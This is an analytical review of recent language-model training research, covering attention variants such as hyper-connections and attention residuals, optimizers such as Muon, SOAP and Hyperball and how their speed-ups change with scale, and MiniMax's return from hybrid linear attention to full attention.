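Sigmoid attention replaces softmax with a function that maps each attention score separately to a number between 0 and 1, so the weights need not add up to 1. In the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, its loss was only 2.4 per cent worse than the baseline's (2.547 against 2.489), but its average task score was 16 points lower (32.2 against 48.3). Scalable softmax, which multiplies the attention scores by a factor that grows with the length of the text, had a loss 3.0 per cent worse than the baseline's and a task score 6 points lower. Attention residuals scored about the same as scalable softmax on the tasks, but their loss was 13 per cent worse.

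Accuracy on LAMBADA fell from 42 per cent to almost zero, while the loss hardly changed. The team thinks this is because sigmoid attention cannot concentrate on a single token. Most text can be predicted without doing that, but LAMBADA often requires the model to pick out one earlier word.

However, the published breakdown does not add up to the reported 16-point drop. According to the team, the other 11 tasks lost 3 to 8 points each. Even if all 11 had lost 8 points, the average would have fallen by only 11 points. The final score of 32 is also roughly what a model would get by guessing on the multiple-choice tasks and scoring zero on LAMBADA. It would be strange for a model with nearly normal loss to have learned nothing useful for any of the 12 tasks.

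The team's implementation suggests another explanation. It divides every attention weight by the length of the text, which was always 1,024 tokens during training, but many test questions are much shorter. If the code used each question's actual length, a 100-token question would produce attention outputs about ten times as large as those in training. Task scores would fall sharply, while the loss, measured on 1,024-token texts, would look almost normal.

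Measuring the loss on short texts would help distinguish the two explanations. The downstream tests were useful either way because they exposed a problem that did not show up in the loss. But the 16-point gap may come from a mismatch between training and testing, which would make it poor evidence that sigmoid attention itself weakens the link between loss and ability.

### Hyper-connections

Two of the other failures conflict with results from large AI companies. The first is hyper-connections, which a team at ByteDance introduced in *Hyper-Connections* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2024). An ordinary Transformer carries one running set of values for each token from layer to layer. Hyper-connections carry several, usually four, in parallel lanes. If X is a table with one row per lane, each step calculates

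X_new = R X + w F(r X)

The weights r combine the lanes into one input for the attention or feed-forward calculation F, the weights w distribute its output among the lanes, and the matrix R mixes the lanes. The model learns all three, and in the main version they also vary with the input. The extra arithmetic is negligible because F still works on a single set of values.

Zhao and colleagues found that hyper-connections lowered the task score by 2 points at 1.2 billion parameters and made training collapse at 3 billion. They suggest that hyper-connections help only at large scale. In support, they write that the original paper reported its gains on a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, and that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, used hyper-connections in DeepSeek-V3, a model of the same size.

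Neither statement agrees with the developers' own papers. The largest language models in the 2024 paper have about 7 billion parameters. In *Frac-Connections* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up from the same team that reduces the design's memory traffic, the largest is again a 7-billion-parameter mixture of experts. DeepSeek's researchers present their own modified version of hyper-connections in *mHC* (Xie, Wei and colleagues, 2025), which cites DeepSeek-V3 as an example of a model with ordinary residual connections. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes the modified version as part of the later V4 series.

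| Model | Training tokens | Change in loss | Change on tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, 1.2B (Zhu and colleagues) | 500B | −0.030 | average 62.5 to 63.8 |
| Dense, 6.9B (Zhu and colleagues) | 500B | −0.022 | average 70.1 to 71.0 |
| Mixture of experts, 6.9B, 1.3B active (Zhu and colleagues) | 500B | −0.028 | ARC-Challenge 41.8 to 47.8 |
| Mixture of experts, 27B, 4.1B active, modified version (Xie and colleagues) | 262B | −0.021 | MMLU 59.0 to 63.4 |

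ARC-Challenge consists of school science questions, and MMLU covers knowledge of many academic subjects.

The first row matters most for the conflict because ByteDance found a gain in a dense model that was almost exactly the size of the Tencent one and shallower, with 16 layers. Scale, depth and mixture of experts therefore cannot explain why ByteDance saw an improvement and Tencent a loss. ByteDance trained for about 20 times as long, which might matter. An unusual training recipe is a less likely explanation, since Zhu and colleagues largely kept their baseline's settings.

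The best explanation is that the two teams tested different designs. Zhao and colleagues explain in an appendix that their software did not give the modification access to each layer's input, so they built a simplified version with two lanes. One lane is the ordinary residual connection, and the other is a slowly changing average of earlier outputs. Their version leaves out the learned reading weights r and the mixing matrix R.

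Those parts account for most of the benefit. When Zhu and colleagues stopped the model from learning r and R, the loss rose by 0.021, which cancelled about 70 per cent of the original gain. Xie and colleagues found that learning R alone produced 0.022 of the total improvement of 0.027. Leaving these parts out would explain a missing gain, but not fully why the simplified version was worse than the baseline, so the slow average may itself have done some harm.

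The full design has a problem at larger scale that ByteDance's small tests did not reveal. In those tests, models with hyper-connections trained more smoothly than the baseline. But when Xie and colleagues trained a 27-billion-parameter model with ordinary hyper-connections, the loss suddenly rose around training step 12,000. They attribute this to repeated multiplication by R. A signal passing through 60 steps is multiplied by 60 such matrices, and nothing keeps their product near a normal size. They measured amplification of up to 3,000 times, which an average increase of about 14 per cent per step would produce.

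They solve this by requiring all entries of R to be non-negative and every row and column to add up to 1. Mixing the lanes then means taking weighted averages, which cannot amplify the signal, and any product of such matrices has the same property. To get such a matrix, the program makes all entries positive and then rescales the columns and rows in turn, 20 times. The result is only approximate, but the largest amplification fell from about 3,000 to 1.6. With four lanes, the method adds 6.7 per cent to training time.

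The modified design beat the baseline at 3, 9 and 27 billion parameters. Training compute grew about 45-fold from the smallest model to the largest, while the relative improvement in loss shrank only slightly. The unmodified design also finished the 27-billion-parameter run well ahead of the baseline on all eight reported benchmarks, despite the surge in loss. The benchmark table gives one result per design and doesn't show the spread between seeds, but the gains on several tasks are 4 points or more.

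Researchers still disagree about how the lanes produce the gain. Alimaskina, Molodtsov and Beznosikov (2026) report in *Analyzing Stream Collapse in Hyper-Connections* that the lanes often exchange little information after an early stage of training and that one lane comes to dominate. Giving the lanes different starting points reduced this and improved performance. The limited exchange is hard to reconcile with the finding that mixing the lanes matters most, unless mixing has most of its effect early in training.

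### Attention residuals

Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, develops the Kimi models and took a different approach to the same part of the Transformer. An ordinary residual connection adds up the outputs of all earlier layers with equal weight, so each new contribution becomes a smaller share of a growing total. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Residuals*, let each layer choose how much of every earlier output to use. The input to step l becomes

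h_l = Σ α_i v_i

where v_i is the output of an earlier step i. To find the weights α_i, the model compares a learned vector for step l with a rescaled copy of each v_i and applies softmax to the results. This is the same operation as attention between words, but it looks back through the layers of the network.

Storing every earlier output takes a lot of memory, so the version for large models groups the layers into blocks and chooses among the block totals. Moonshot's team reports a consistent gain across the model sizes in its scaling experiments. *Meta-Attention* (2026), a secondhand source, gives the compute multiplier as 1.25. The team then tested the block version in a mixture-of-experts model with 48 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Sebastian Raschka's explainer *Attention Residuals* says this test compared two models trained from scratch,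 and that the new design matched or beat the ordinary one on every reported benchmark. He calls the improvements modest and puts the overhead at about 4 per cent in training and 2 per cent in use.

Moonshot has since put the design into its main product, Kimi K3. *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026) reports that the model has 93 layers grouped into 8 such blocks. Moonshot released the model's parameters in July 2026, according to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*.

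The block version has improved results in at least one other developer's models, and such outside replication is more informative than adoption by the inventor. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on a separately developed model, gives results for models of 5 to 15 billion parameters. The loss fell by about 0.017, and accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose by 4.9 points.

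In the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, attention residuals raised the loss by 0.33, nearly 20 times the size of the improvement in the AliceAI models. They argue that a coding error cannot explain the result, because they checked their version line by line against the original equations, and that the benefit may be specific to large mixture-of-experts models. Their data offer little support for the second explanation. If the design became useful with size, the damage should have shrunk between 1.2 and 3 billion parameters, but it grew slightly, from 6.1 to 6.7 points.

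Their version also differs from other descriptions of the method. It divides the comparison scores by the square root of the model's width, about 45 for the smaller model, which Raschka's account does not do. This brings the weights closer to a plain average of all earlier layers, so the learned vectors must grow much larger before the model can favour one layer over another. The vectors start at zero in Raschka's account and at small random values in the Tencent team's version, but the division makes that difference unimportant. *When Does Routing Become Interpretable?* (2026) reports that Moonshot's released code also includes an adjustable bonus for the block in progress, which the Tencent formula omits.

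None of these differences proves that the reimplementation caused the failure. *Delta Attention Residuals* (2026) criticizes the original method, arguing that the stored totals resemble one another too closely for deep layers to choose sharply among them, and proposes storing the changes instead. Such a weakness might do more damage under a training recipe that suits ordinary residual connections. The direct way to settle the matter would be to run Moonshot's released code with the Tencent data and settings, first at 1.2 billion parameters and then in a larger model.

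*Multi-Stream Attention Residuals* (2026) compares ordinary residual connections, DeepSeek's version of hyper-connections, attention residuals and a combination of the last two at four model sizes, starting with 2.2 billion parameters, of which 0.34 billion are active. This comparison could partly answer whether improvements survive at larger scale, but the paper's main measure is a compute multiplier averaged over the four sizes, which doesn't show whether the multiplier rises or falls as the models grow.

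Zhao and colleagues' main conclusion holds without the two disputed designs. Of the 17 remaining modifications, only six beat the baseline by more than two standard deviations at 1.2 billion parameters. But a modification can fail in a shared codebase for several reasons. LayerScale, another of the six that did worse, multiplies each layer's output by learned factors that start at 0.0001, and its inventors had tuned their other settings to suit that value. For hyper-connections, the evidence suggests that a simplified reimplementation caused the failure, and gives no reason to think that the gain requires a large model.

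## Optimizers whose speed-up shrank as models grew

Unlike the modifications in the last two sections, a new optimizer changes only the procedure that adjusts the parameters, so a developer can adopt it without redesigning the model. Any saving applies to pretraining, the most expensive stage of training. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2026) puts pretraining at over 95 per cent of the cost of DeepSeek-V3. The study, first released in September 2025, measured the same optimizers at several model sizes and found that the advantage of the best ones shrank as the models grew.

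### How AdamW and Muon adjust the parameters

At each step, the training program calculates a gradient from a batch of text. The gradient gives the rate at which the loss would change as each parameter increased. The simplest optimizer moves each parameter a short distance in the direction that lowers the loss. But gradients vary widely in size across parameters and fluctuate from batch to batch, so a single step length does not suit them all.

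AdamW, the usual choice for language models, keeps two running averages for each parameter w. If g is the current gradient, they are

m = β₁ m_prev + (1 − β₁) g

v = β₂ v_prev + (1 − β₂) g²

and the parameter becomes

w − η m / (√v + ε) − η λ w

The first average smooths out the fluctuations. Dividing by √v, the typical recent size of the gradient, makes the steps about equally long for parameters with small and large gradients. η is the learning rate, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The last term, weight decay, pulls every parameter slightly towards zero.

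AdamW treats each parameter separately, although most of them belong to matrices. Muon, which Keller Jordan and colleagues published in 2024, works on a whole matrix at once. It keeps a running average of the gradients, M, and relies on the fact that any matrix can be written as

M = U Σ Vᵀ

This expresses the update as a sum of independent patterns, with their strengths listed in Σ. A few strong patterns can dominate the update. Muon orthogonalizes the update, which means it sets all the strengths to 1 and uses U Vᵀ instead, so weak patterns count as much as strong ones.

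A 2×2 matrix shows how AdamW and Muon differ. Suppose M has 5.5 in both diagonal positions and 4.5 in the other two. It combines a pattern of strength 10, in which all four entries move together, with a pattern of strength 1, in which the diagonal entries move opposite to the other two. If the gradient keeps these values, AdamW divides each entry by its own size and moves all four equally, so the weaker pattern disappears. Muon gives both patterns a strength of 1, so its step is 1 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere.

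Calculating U and V exactly at every step would be slow, so Muon approximates the result with a few rounds of matrix multiplication. Each round replaces X, a scaled-down copy of M, with

aX + b(XXᵀ)X + c(XXᵀ)²X

This changes each strength s to as + bs³ + cs⁵ and leaves the patterns unchanged. With the usual constants (a = 3.4445, b = −4.775 and c = 2.0315), five rounds bring both strengths in the example to about 0.7.

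Developers use Muon for the matrices inside the layers and AdamW for the rest, such as the table of token vectors. Muon stores one running average instead of AdamW's two, which halves the memory for these averages, as *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) points out. But Muon needs extra computation, and *Turbo-Muon* (2025) puts the typical overhead at 10 to 20 per cent.

SOAP is a more elaborate matrix-based optimizer. It rotates the gradient into coordinates where its rows and columns are nearly uncorrelated, takes an AdamW-style step there, and rotates the result back.

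### Eleven optimizers at up to 1.2 billion parameters

Inventors of new optimizers have typically claimed speed-ups of 1.4 to 2 times over AdamW. Wen and colleagues compared AdamW with ten alternatives on models of 130, 300 and 520 million parameters, then tested AdamW and a few of the leading alternatives at 1.2 billion. They trained on one to eight times the Chinchilla-optimal amount of text and judged each run by its final loss on held-out web text.

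They spent most of their effort on tuning. For each optimizer, they varied one hyperparameter at a time, kept any value that lowered the loss by more than 0.003, and repeated this until no change helped. They did this in six settings, and in six more they retuned only the hyperparameters whose best values had shifted with scale. For the 1.2-billion-parameter models, they predicted the best values from a formula fitted to the smaller ones. A full search for AdamW at that size confirmed that its predicted settings gave a loss within 0.003 of the best. They describe no such check for Muon, and even a small tuning error could distort an advantage of only 10 per cent.

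Their speed-up is a compute multiplier measured in training tokens, so it excludes the optimizer's own computation. They fitted AdamW's curve separately at each model size as αD^(−B) + β, where D is the number of tokens.

The highest speed-up over AdamW was about 1.4 times, at the smallest model size. On models with up to 520 million parameters, matrix-based optimizers averaged about 1.3 times, while optimizers that treat each parameter separately averaged less than 1.2. At 1.2 billion parameters, Muon and SOAP were only about 1.1 times as fast as AdamW, and no longer clearly faster than NAdamW, a minor variant of AdamW. Muon's lower loss did not improve downstream results either. After 193 billion tokens, the Muon model averaged 66.98 per cent on ten tasks, and the AdamW model averaged 67.15 per cent.

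At a fixed model size, however, the advantage of the leading matrix-based optimizers grew as the amount of training text rose from one to eight times the Chinchilla amount. Muon led at the lower amounts, but SOAP and Kron, another matrix-based method, outperformed it at eight times. Developers often train commercial models well past the Chinchilla amount, so a forecast based on model size alone may be too pessimistic.

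### Two faults in the earlier claims

Wen and colleagues blame the inflated claims partly on badly tuned baselines. Many earlier papers took AdamW's learning rate from the GPT-3 recipe, even for models of about 100 million parameters. Changing only the learning rate made AdamW up to twice as fast, a gain as large as most of the claimed speed-ups.

For a fair comparison, each optimizer must be tuned separately, because the best settings can differ. The best weight decay was about 0.6 for Lion, an optimizer that researchers found by automated search, and 0.1 for AdamW. SOAP's inventors had tuned their baseline separately. They claimed a speed-up of only 1.4 times, which was closer to the measured value than any other published claim.

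Some researchers also measured the loss too early. Training normally ends with a phase in which the learning rate falls to nearly zero. While the learning rate is high, the parameters keep overshooting, and the loss drops quickly once the rate falls and the steps become shorter. An optimizer can therefore have a lower loss than another for most of a run but a higher loss at the end. Wen and colleagues saw the loss curves of different optimizers cross several times during this final phase.

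Kaddour, Key and colleagues (2023) had already described a version of this problem in *No Train No Gain*. If two methods run for the same number of steps and a researcher compares them when the faster new method finishes, the baseline's learning rate is still high, so its loss looks worse than it would at the end of a shorter run. To avoid this, they gave each method 6, 12 or 24 hours on one GPU and made the learning rate reach its minimum when the time ran out.

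Under these conditions, neither Lion nor Sophia beat AdamW on downstream tasks after 24 hours, although Sophia had been introduced with a claimed twofold speed-up. A third method, layer stacking, trains a shallow network first and then duplicates its layers. On one of the two models tested, it scored 38.9 on a set of instruction-following tasks with a 6-hour budget, compared with 34.2 for the baseline. With 24 hours, it again scored 38.9, but the baseline reached 39.5. Its advantage therefore disappeared with longer training, at the same model size.

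Careful tuning has not settled which optimizer is best. In *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025) trained 2,900 models with up to 720 million parameters. Two refinements of AdamW, AdEMAMix and MARS, outperformed Muon at the largest size. Wen and colleagues attribute the disagreement with their own results largely to batch size. Semenov's team used batches of about 20,000 or 100,000 tokens in its most heavily tuned experiments, while Wen's team used at least 400,000. Smaller batches give noisier gradients, which favours methods that do more averaging. Wen and colleagues also argue that Semenov's team set the learning rates too low for the largest models. These explanations are plausible but preliminary.

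### Extending the trend to larger models

The headline speed-up of the matrix-based optimizers over AdamW fell from 1.4 at 0.1 billion parameters to 1.1 at 1.2 billion. If it kept falling in a straight line against the logarithm of model size, it would reach 1 near 2.7 billion parameters, and beyond that size these optimizers would be worse than AdamW.

The exact position means little because Wen and colleagues give a speed-up of 1.4 in their abstract but 1.3 for Muon and SOAP in their introduction, and 1.1 is a rounded figure. The next table shows how much the answer depends on such details.

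| Speed-up at 0.1B | Speed-up at 1.2B | Shape of the curve | Size at which the speed-up reaches 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 1.1 | straight line | 2.7B |
| 1.3 | 1.1 | straight line | 4.2B |
| 1.4 | 1.05 | straight line | 1.7B |
| 1.4 | 1.14 | straight line | 4.6B |
| 1.4 | 1.1 | the gain falls to a quarter with each twelvefold increase in size | never |

The curve in the last row still gives a speed-up of about 1.04 at 7 billion parameters. It passes through the same two points as the line in the first row, so those points cannot show which shape is right.

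Wen and colleagues made a better-founded forecast by fitting separate scaling laws to AdamW and Muon, using 16 runs. They predicted that Muon would have a slightly higher loss than AdamW for a 7-billion-parameter model trained on the Chinchilla-optimal amount of text. This was still a long extrapolation, because such a model is nearly six times the size of their largest one.

### Hyperball and the size of the weights

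Some of the same researchers later found that the shrinking advantage depended on how they used weight decay. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (Wen, Dang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the fact that Transformers repeatedly rescale their internal values, so multiplying every entry of a weight matrix by the same number often has little effect on the output. The output then depends mainly on the matrix's direction, meaning the proportions between its entries.

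An update of a given length changes a matrix's direction less when the matrix has a larger norm, just as a metre's walk covers a smaller angle on a larger circle. Updates tend to increase the norm and weight decay reduces it, so the norm eventually settles at a level that depends on the training settings. A developer who sets the weight decay therefore also indirectly sets how fast the matrix's direction changes.

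Their method, Hyperball, controls the turning directly. It takes the update u from another optimizer, such as Muon, and changes the matrix W to

R × unit(W − η R × unit(u))

Here R is the matrix's initial size (the square root of the sum of its squared entries), and unit() rescales a matrix to size 1. The size of W never changes, and each step turns it by an angle of at most about η radians.

At 1.2 billion parameters, Muon with ordinary weight decay was again about 10 per cent faster than AdamW. With Hyperball it was 20 to 30 per cent faster, and the advantage grew as the training text increased from one to eight times the Chinchilla amount. Much of the earlier decline in speed-up may therefore have come from the training recipe used with Muon rather than from orthogonalization.

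Hyperball also made the best learning rate more stable as depth changed, so the rate is easier to carry over from a small model to a large one. The best rate varied by a factor of about 1.4 between networks of 4 and 512 layers, compared with about 3 for ordinary AdamW and about 4 for ordinary Muon.

The team then trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 159 billion tokens, about 20 per parameter. Muon with Hyperball finished with a loss 0.04 lower than AdamW's. The first study had predicted that Muon would fall behind in a similar setting, but that prediction was for ordinary Muon, so this result does not refute it. The researchers also chose the hyperparameters for both runs by hand, and their first study had shown that such comparisons can easily mislead.

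A small-scale test could have missed Hyperball's benefit. On a public benchmark that counts the steps a small model needs to reach a target loss, Hyperball reduced AdamW's step count from 5,625 to 4,875. Muon took 3,325 steps with or without Hyperball, and its final loss was almost the same in both cases.

### Muon in models of 8 billion parameters and more

*SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (Khona, Vavre and colleagues, 2026) tested these optimizers on much larger runs at NVIDIA. Its two main comparisons used mixture-of-experts models, one with 30 billion parameters (3 billion active) trained on 3 trillion tokens, and one with 72 billion parameters (8 billion active) trained on 1 trillion. Training each model took about 5 × 10²² FLOP, a ten-thousandth of Epoch's largest published estimate of training compute.

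| Benchmark score | 30B, AdamW | 30B, Muon | 72B, AdamW | 72B, Muon with double batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 54.5 | 58.2 | 57.5 | 59.6 |
| Coding average | 62.2 | 62.2 | 59.0 | 63.5 |
| Mathematics average | 79.7 | 82.5 | 84.0 | 80.8 |
| Commonsense average | 81.9 | 82.4 | 82.7 | 83.3 |

With equal batches, Muon also reached a lower training loss. The 72-billion-parameter comparison is less controlled because the Muon run used twice as much text per step and built up to that amount gradually. The team also matched the typical size of the updates rather than tuning the learning rate separately for each optimizer, which probably favoured AdamW if the original settings came from AdamW recipes.

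These results make a reversal near 7 billion parameters seem less likely. They do not show whether the speed-up is still about 1.1, because Khona and colleagues did not convert the gains over AdamW into a compute multiplier. The 30-billion-parameter model was also trained on 1,000 tokens per active parameter, and the matrix-based methods had done relatively better with more text in the smaller tests.

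SOAP had a stability problem that became serious only in a larger model. To save time, its standard software updates the rotated coordinates only about every ten steps, and it leaves the current gradient out of the calculation. With large batches, this caused repeated loss spikes in a 621-million-parameter model, but training recovered. At 8 billion parameters, the same method made training diverge. Khona and colleagues fixed this by updating the coordinates at every step with the current gradient.

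Moonshot AI's researchers reported that Muon was about twice as efficient as AdamW in compute-optimal pretraining, according to *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?*. *MuonAll* (2025) describes how they added weight decay to Muon, adjusted the size of its updates, and trained Moonlight, a mixture of experts with 16 billion parameters, on 5.7 trillion tokens. Moonshot later used a variant called MuonClip to train its much larger Kimi K2.

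Wen and colleagues cite Moonshot's efficiency study as an example of both faults. It used the same learning rate and weight decay for both optimizers, and it relied on results from the middle of training.

Kimi K2's use of a Muon variant does not settle the disagreement because, as with SwiGLU, adoption is not a controlled comparison. A company might choose Muon for other reasons, such as its lower memory use. Khona and colleagues also found that it tolerates larger batches than AdamW, which lets a developer spread the work over more chips and finish sooner. Kimi K2 does show that a Muon variant can complete a very large run, which was not guaranteed after SOAP failed at 8 billion parameters.

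### Equal data and equal time

Comparing optimizers by token count ignores the time each one takes. In *When Does Muon Actually Win?*, Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues (2026) compared Muon and AdamW both after the same amount of data and after the same training time. They used two language models, with 17.7 and 33.6 million parameters, and two small image classifiers. They gave each optimizer 23 candidate settings and five final runs per task.

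When trained on the same amount of data, Muon had a lower test loss than AdamW in all 20 pairs of runs. Its average loss during training was 3.3 and 4.5 per cent lower on the two language models. When training time was equal instead, AdamW's average loss on those models was 7.0 and 3.4 per cent lower. Muon still did better on images, where its advantage per example was large enough to make up for its slower steps. The optimizer took 56 to 70 per cent of training time with Muon, compared with 6 to 9 per cent with AdamW.

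This slowdown should not carry over to large batches, because Muon orthogonalizes each matrix once per step however much text the batch contains. For a square matrix with r rows, k rounds of the approximation take about 6kr³ operations, and training on B tokens takes about 6r²B, so orthogonalizing adds a fraction of about kr/B to the training arithmetic. That fraction is 47 per cent for the larger language model in this test (r = 384, B = 4,096, k = 5) and 0.3 per cent for NVIDIA's 8-billion-parameter model (r = 4,096, B = 25 million, k = 16).

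Moving data between chips can still make Muon slow, because Muon needs a whole matrix and each chip in a large run often holds only part of it. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Muon for Diffusion Transformers*, measured this at Meta on 256 GPUs, using models with 1.3 to 15 billion parameters that create images by gradually removing noise. The optimizer took more than 40 per cent of the time in each training step at every model size.

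Muon's benefit per step did not clearly decline as these image models grew. Image quality was measured by the statistical distance between generated and real images. After 60,000 steps, Muon had reduced this distance by 15 per cent at 1.3 billion parameters, 19 per cent at 4 billion, 18 per cent at 9 billion and 17 per cent at 15 billion. These percentages are not compute multipliers, and image models may behave differently from language models, but the results show that a matrix-based optimizer can keep its advantage as models grow.

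AdamW reached the same intermediate losses in less time than Muon at all four sizes, although Muon ended with a lower loss. The objection from Kaddour and colleagues applies here too. Muon's runs took longer, so a fair comparison would let AdamW take more steps and finish its schedule at the same time as Muon. The Meta team reduced Muon's computation by orthogonalizing at only one step in three and using a simpler rescaling for the others. This cut the time per step by 16 to 24 per cent and kept most of the gain in quality.

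### Results after fine-tuning

After pretraining, developers usually fine-tune a model, training it further on a smaller set of examples for a particular purpose. This can damage what the model learned earlier. In *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, Li, Gai and colleagues (2026) asked which optimizer gives the better trade-off between learning the new task and forgetting the pretraining text.

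Researchers pretrained models of 30 to 600 million parameters on up to 154 billion tokens, then ran about 29,000 fine-tuning experiments on four datasets. When they tuned for pretraining loss, Muon had a lower loss than AdamW at every amount of data. After fine-tuning, however, Muon kept its advantage only in models pretrained on relatively little text, while AdamW gave the better trade-off in those pretrained on more.

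AdamW overtook Muon earlier in larger models. On a set of mathematics questions, this happened at 320 tokens per parameter in the 30-million-parameter model and at 10 in the 600-million-parameter model. Ten is half the Chinchilla ratio, so a compute-optimal 600-million-parameter model would already be past the crossover. The exact crossover point varied between datasets, but it also came earlier in larger models on the others.

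Li and colleagues suggest two causes. At a fixed number of tokens per parameter, Muon's lead in pretraining loss shrank as models grew, as it had in the Stanford benchmark. Muon-trained models also forgot more than AdamW-trained ones, by a growing margin. A mismatch between the pretraining and fine-tuning optimizers is an unlikely explanation, because the team fine-tuned the Muon models with both optimizers.

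To explain the forgetting, they took the score a model gives the correct next token, subtracted the average score of the wrong tokens, and divided the result by the spread of the wrong tokens' scores. The higher this ratio, the more fine-tuning can disturb the scores before a wrong token scores highest. Muon models had the higher ratio after training on little text, and AdamW models had the higher ratio after training on a lot.

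The team also proved a related result for a simple single-matrix memory. With enough data, ordinary gradient descent produces a higher ratio than Muon, and gradient descent's advantage grows with the amount of data towards a factor of 3π/8, or about 1.18. The proof covers only one training step and replaces AdamW with a simpler optimizer, so it gives limited support to the explanation for real language models.

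If the crossover keeps moving earlier, AdamW could be the better choice for nearly every large model that developers plan to fine-tune. But the largest model in the experiment had only 600 million parameters, and the Hyperball results show that changing how developers control weight size can alter such a trend. Testing whether the trend continues would require fine-tuning models of several billion parameters that differ only in their pretraining optimizer, with Hyperball among the optimizers tested.

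## Cheaper attention in MiniMax's models

The modifications and optimizers described so far were meant to produce a better model with the same amount of computation. More efficient forms of attention are meant to produce an equally good model with less, so small-scale tests have to rule out a hidden loss of quality, which is harder than detecting a gain. MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, built two very large models with a more efficient form of attention, then returned to standard attention in October 2025. It explained that its small models with efficient attention had looked as good as ordinary ones on the usual benchmarks, but larger ones were worse at multi-step reasoning.

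### Why the cost of attention grows with the square of the length

In standard attention, the model computes three vectors for every token: a query, a key and a value. It compares the current token's query with the key of every earlier token, turns the scores into weights with softmax, and adds up the values using those weights. A text of N tokens requires about N²/2 comparisons, so doubling the length quadruples the computation. The model also has to keep every key and value in memory.

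Linear attention leaves out the softmax. The output for a query q is then the sum of (q·k)v over all earlier tokens, and the model can rearrange this sum so that it combines the keys and values first. It keeps a running table S, adds each new token to it, and reads the output o from it:

S_t = S_(t−1) + k_t v_tᵀ

o_t = S_tᵀ q_t

MiniMax's first model of this kind runs 64 copies of attention, called heads, in parallel in each layer, and each head uses vectors of 128 numbers. For a text of 100,000 tokens, one standard head processes about 5 billion pairs of tokens. Each pair takes 256 operations to compute the score and 256 to add the value, or about 2.6 trillion operations in total. A linear head needs about 65,500 operations per token to update and read its table, or about 6.6 billion in total, about 390 times fewer. At 200,000 tokens, a linear head needs about 780 times fewer operations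 than a standard one.

The saving for the whole model is smaller because the feed-forward layers need as much arithmetic as before. The formulas in *MiniMax-01* (2025) imply that using linear attention in seven of every eight layers would cut the training arithmetic of a dense model of this width by about 15 per cent for sequences of 8,192 tokens, and by 84 per cent for sequences of a million.

But the table stays at 16,384 numbers per head no matter how long the text is. As the model adds more tokens, their contributions overlap, and it can no longer recover each one exactly. A hybrid model therefore keeps some standard layers among the linear ones.

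### The small-scale tests

MiniMax trained models with standard, linear and hybrid attention, ranging from 70 million to 7 billion parameters, on up to 300 billion tokens. The purely linear models did about as well as the standard ones on most tasks but failed to find a fact hidden in a long text. The hybrid models, which used standard attention in one of every eight layers, matched or beat the standard models, including on this retrieval task.

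The pretraining loss curves also favoured the hybrid, so they gave a developer no reason to reject it. The team fitted a loss of 3.7087 × C^(−0.0798) for standard attention and 3.4797 × C^(−0.0763) for the hybrid. If C is in units of 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which fits the model sizes in the paper, the hybrid's compute multiplier is about 1.8 near the largest test models. It falls by about 10 per cent with each tenfold increase in compute and would not reach 1 until roughly 10²⁸ FLOP, well above Epoch's largest published estimate for a real model. The exact values are not very reliable, because the team used one learning rate for every model and fitted no irreducible loss.

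Another result suggested that hybrids would get easier to build with scale. Shallow models needed substantially more standard layers to perform as well as deep ones, and large models are usually deeper.

MiniMax then compared two mixture-of-experts models with 28 billion parameters, 5 billion of them active, after training each on a trillion tokens. The hybrid scored higher on six of eight benchmarks, including BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks (32.2 against 28.2), and MMLU (49.5 against 49.3). It scored slightly lower on GSM8K (18.5 against 18.8).

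The company then built MiniMax-Text-01, a hybrid with 456 billion parameters, 45.9 billion of them active. *MiniMax-M1* (2025) describes a reasoning model built on it that can write tens of thousands of tokens before it answers. M1 needs about a quarter as many operations as DeepSeek's R1 to generate 100,000 tokens.

### The weakness that appeared in larger models

M2, released in October 2025, has 229.9 billion parameters and full attention in all 62 layers. Haohai Sun, who led its pretraining, explained the change in *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?*. The small hybrids had looked just as good as models with full attention on MMLU, BIG-Bench Hard, MATH and LongBench, but at a larger scale the hybrid had clear deficits in complex multi-hop reasoning. Answering a multi-hop question takes several steps, each of which determines what to look for next. For example, a question might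 ask for the birthplace of the architect of a building that a text mentions only by its nickname.

It is hard to judge how serious this deficit was because neither Sun's post nor the discussion of attention in *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) gives scores for it, names the tests that revealed it, or states the model's size. MiniMax developed proxy metrics, simpler measurements meant to track the weakness, and adjusted the hybrid until it seemed to match full attention on them. Sun did not know whether the proxies would still predict real performance in even larger models, or whether the hybrid had other hidden weaknesses, and the company had not run the experiments to find out. MiniMax abandoned the hybrid because it no longer trusted the proxies.

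Theory gives some reason to expect this weakness. *Improving the Expressive Power of Hybrid Sequence Models via Multi-Hop Retrieval* (2026) proves a limit for blocks that combine recurrent layers, which keep a fixed-size memory, with a single attention layer. To apply one function to the output of another, a simple form of multi-hop reasoning, such a block needs a capacity that grows at least as fast as the square root of the problem size. The theorem doesn't apply directly to MiniMax-Text-01, which has ten standard attention layers, but it shows that a model can be good at single retrievals and still have trouble chaining them.

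The M2 report does give figures for a different hybrid, which MiniMax also rejected. To save compute, some of its layers use sliding-window attention, in which each token can look back only at a fixed number of recent tokens. RULER is a set of artificial long-text tests.

| Test | Full attention | Sliding-window hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 85.5 | 85.6 |
| MATH | 60.3 | 60.3 |
| RULER, finding common words in 32,000 tokens | 99.0 | 99.0 |
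| RULER, finding common words in 128,000 tokens | 90.0 | 72.0 |
| RULER, several retrievals in 128,000 tokens | 99.0 | 93.0 |
| Translating a rare language from a reference text | 60.0 | 45.0 |

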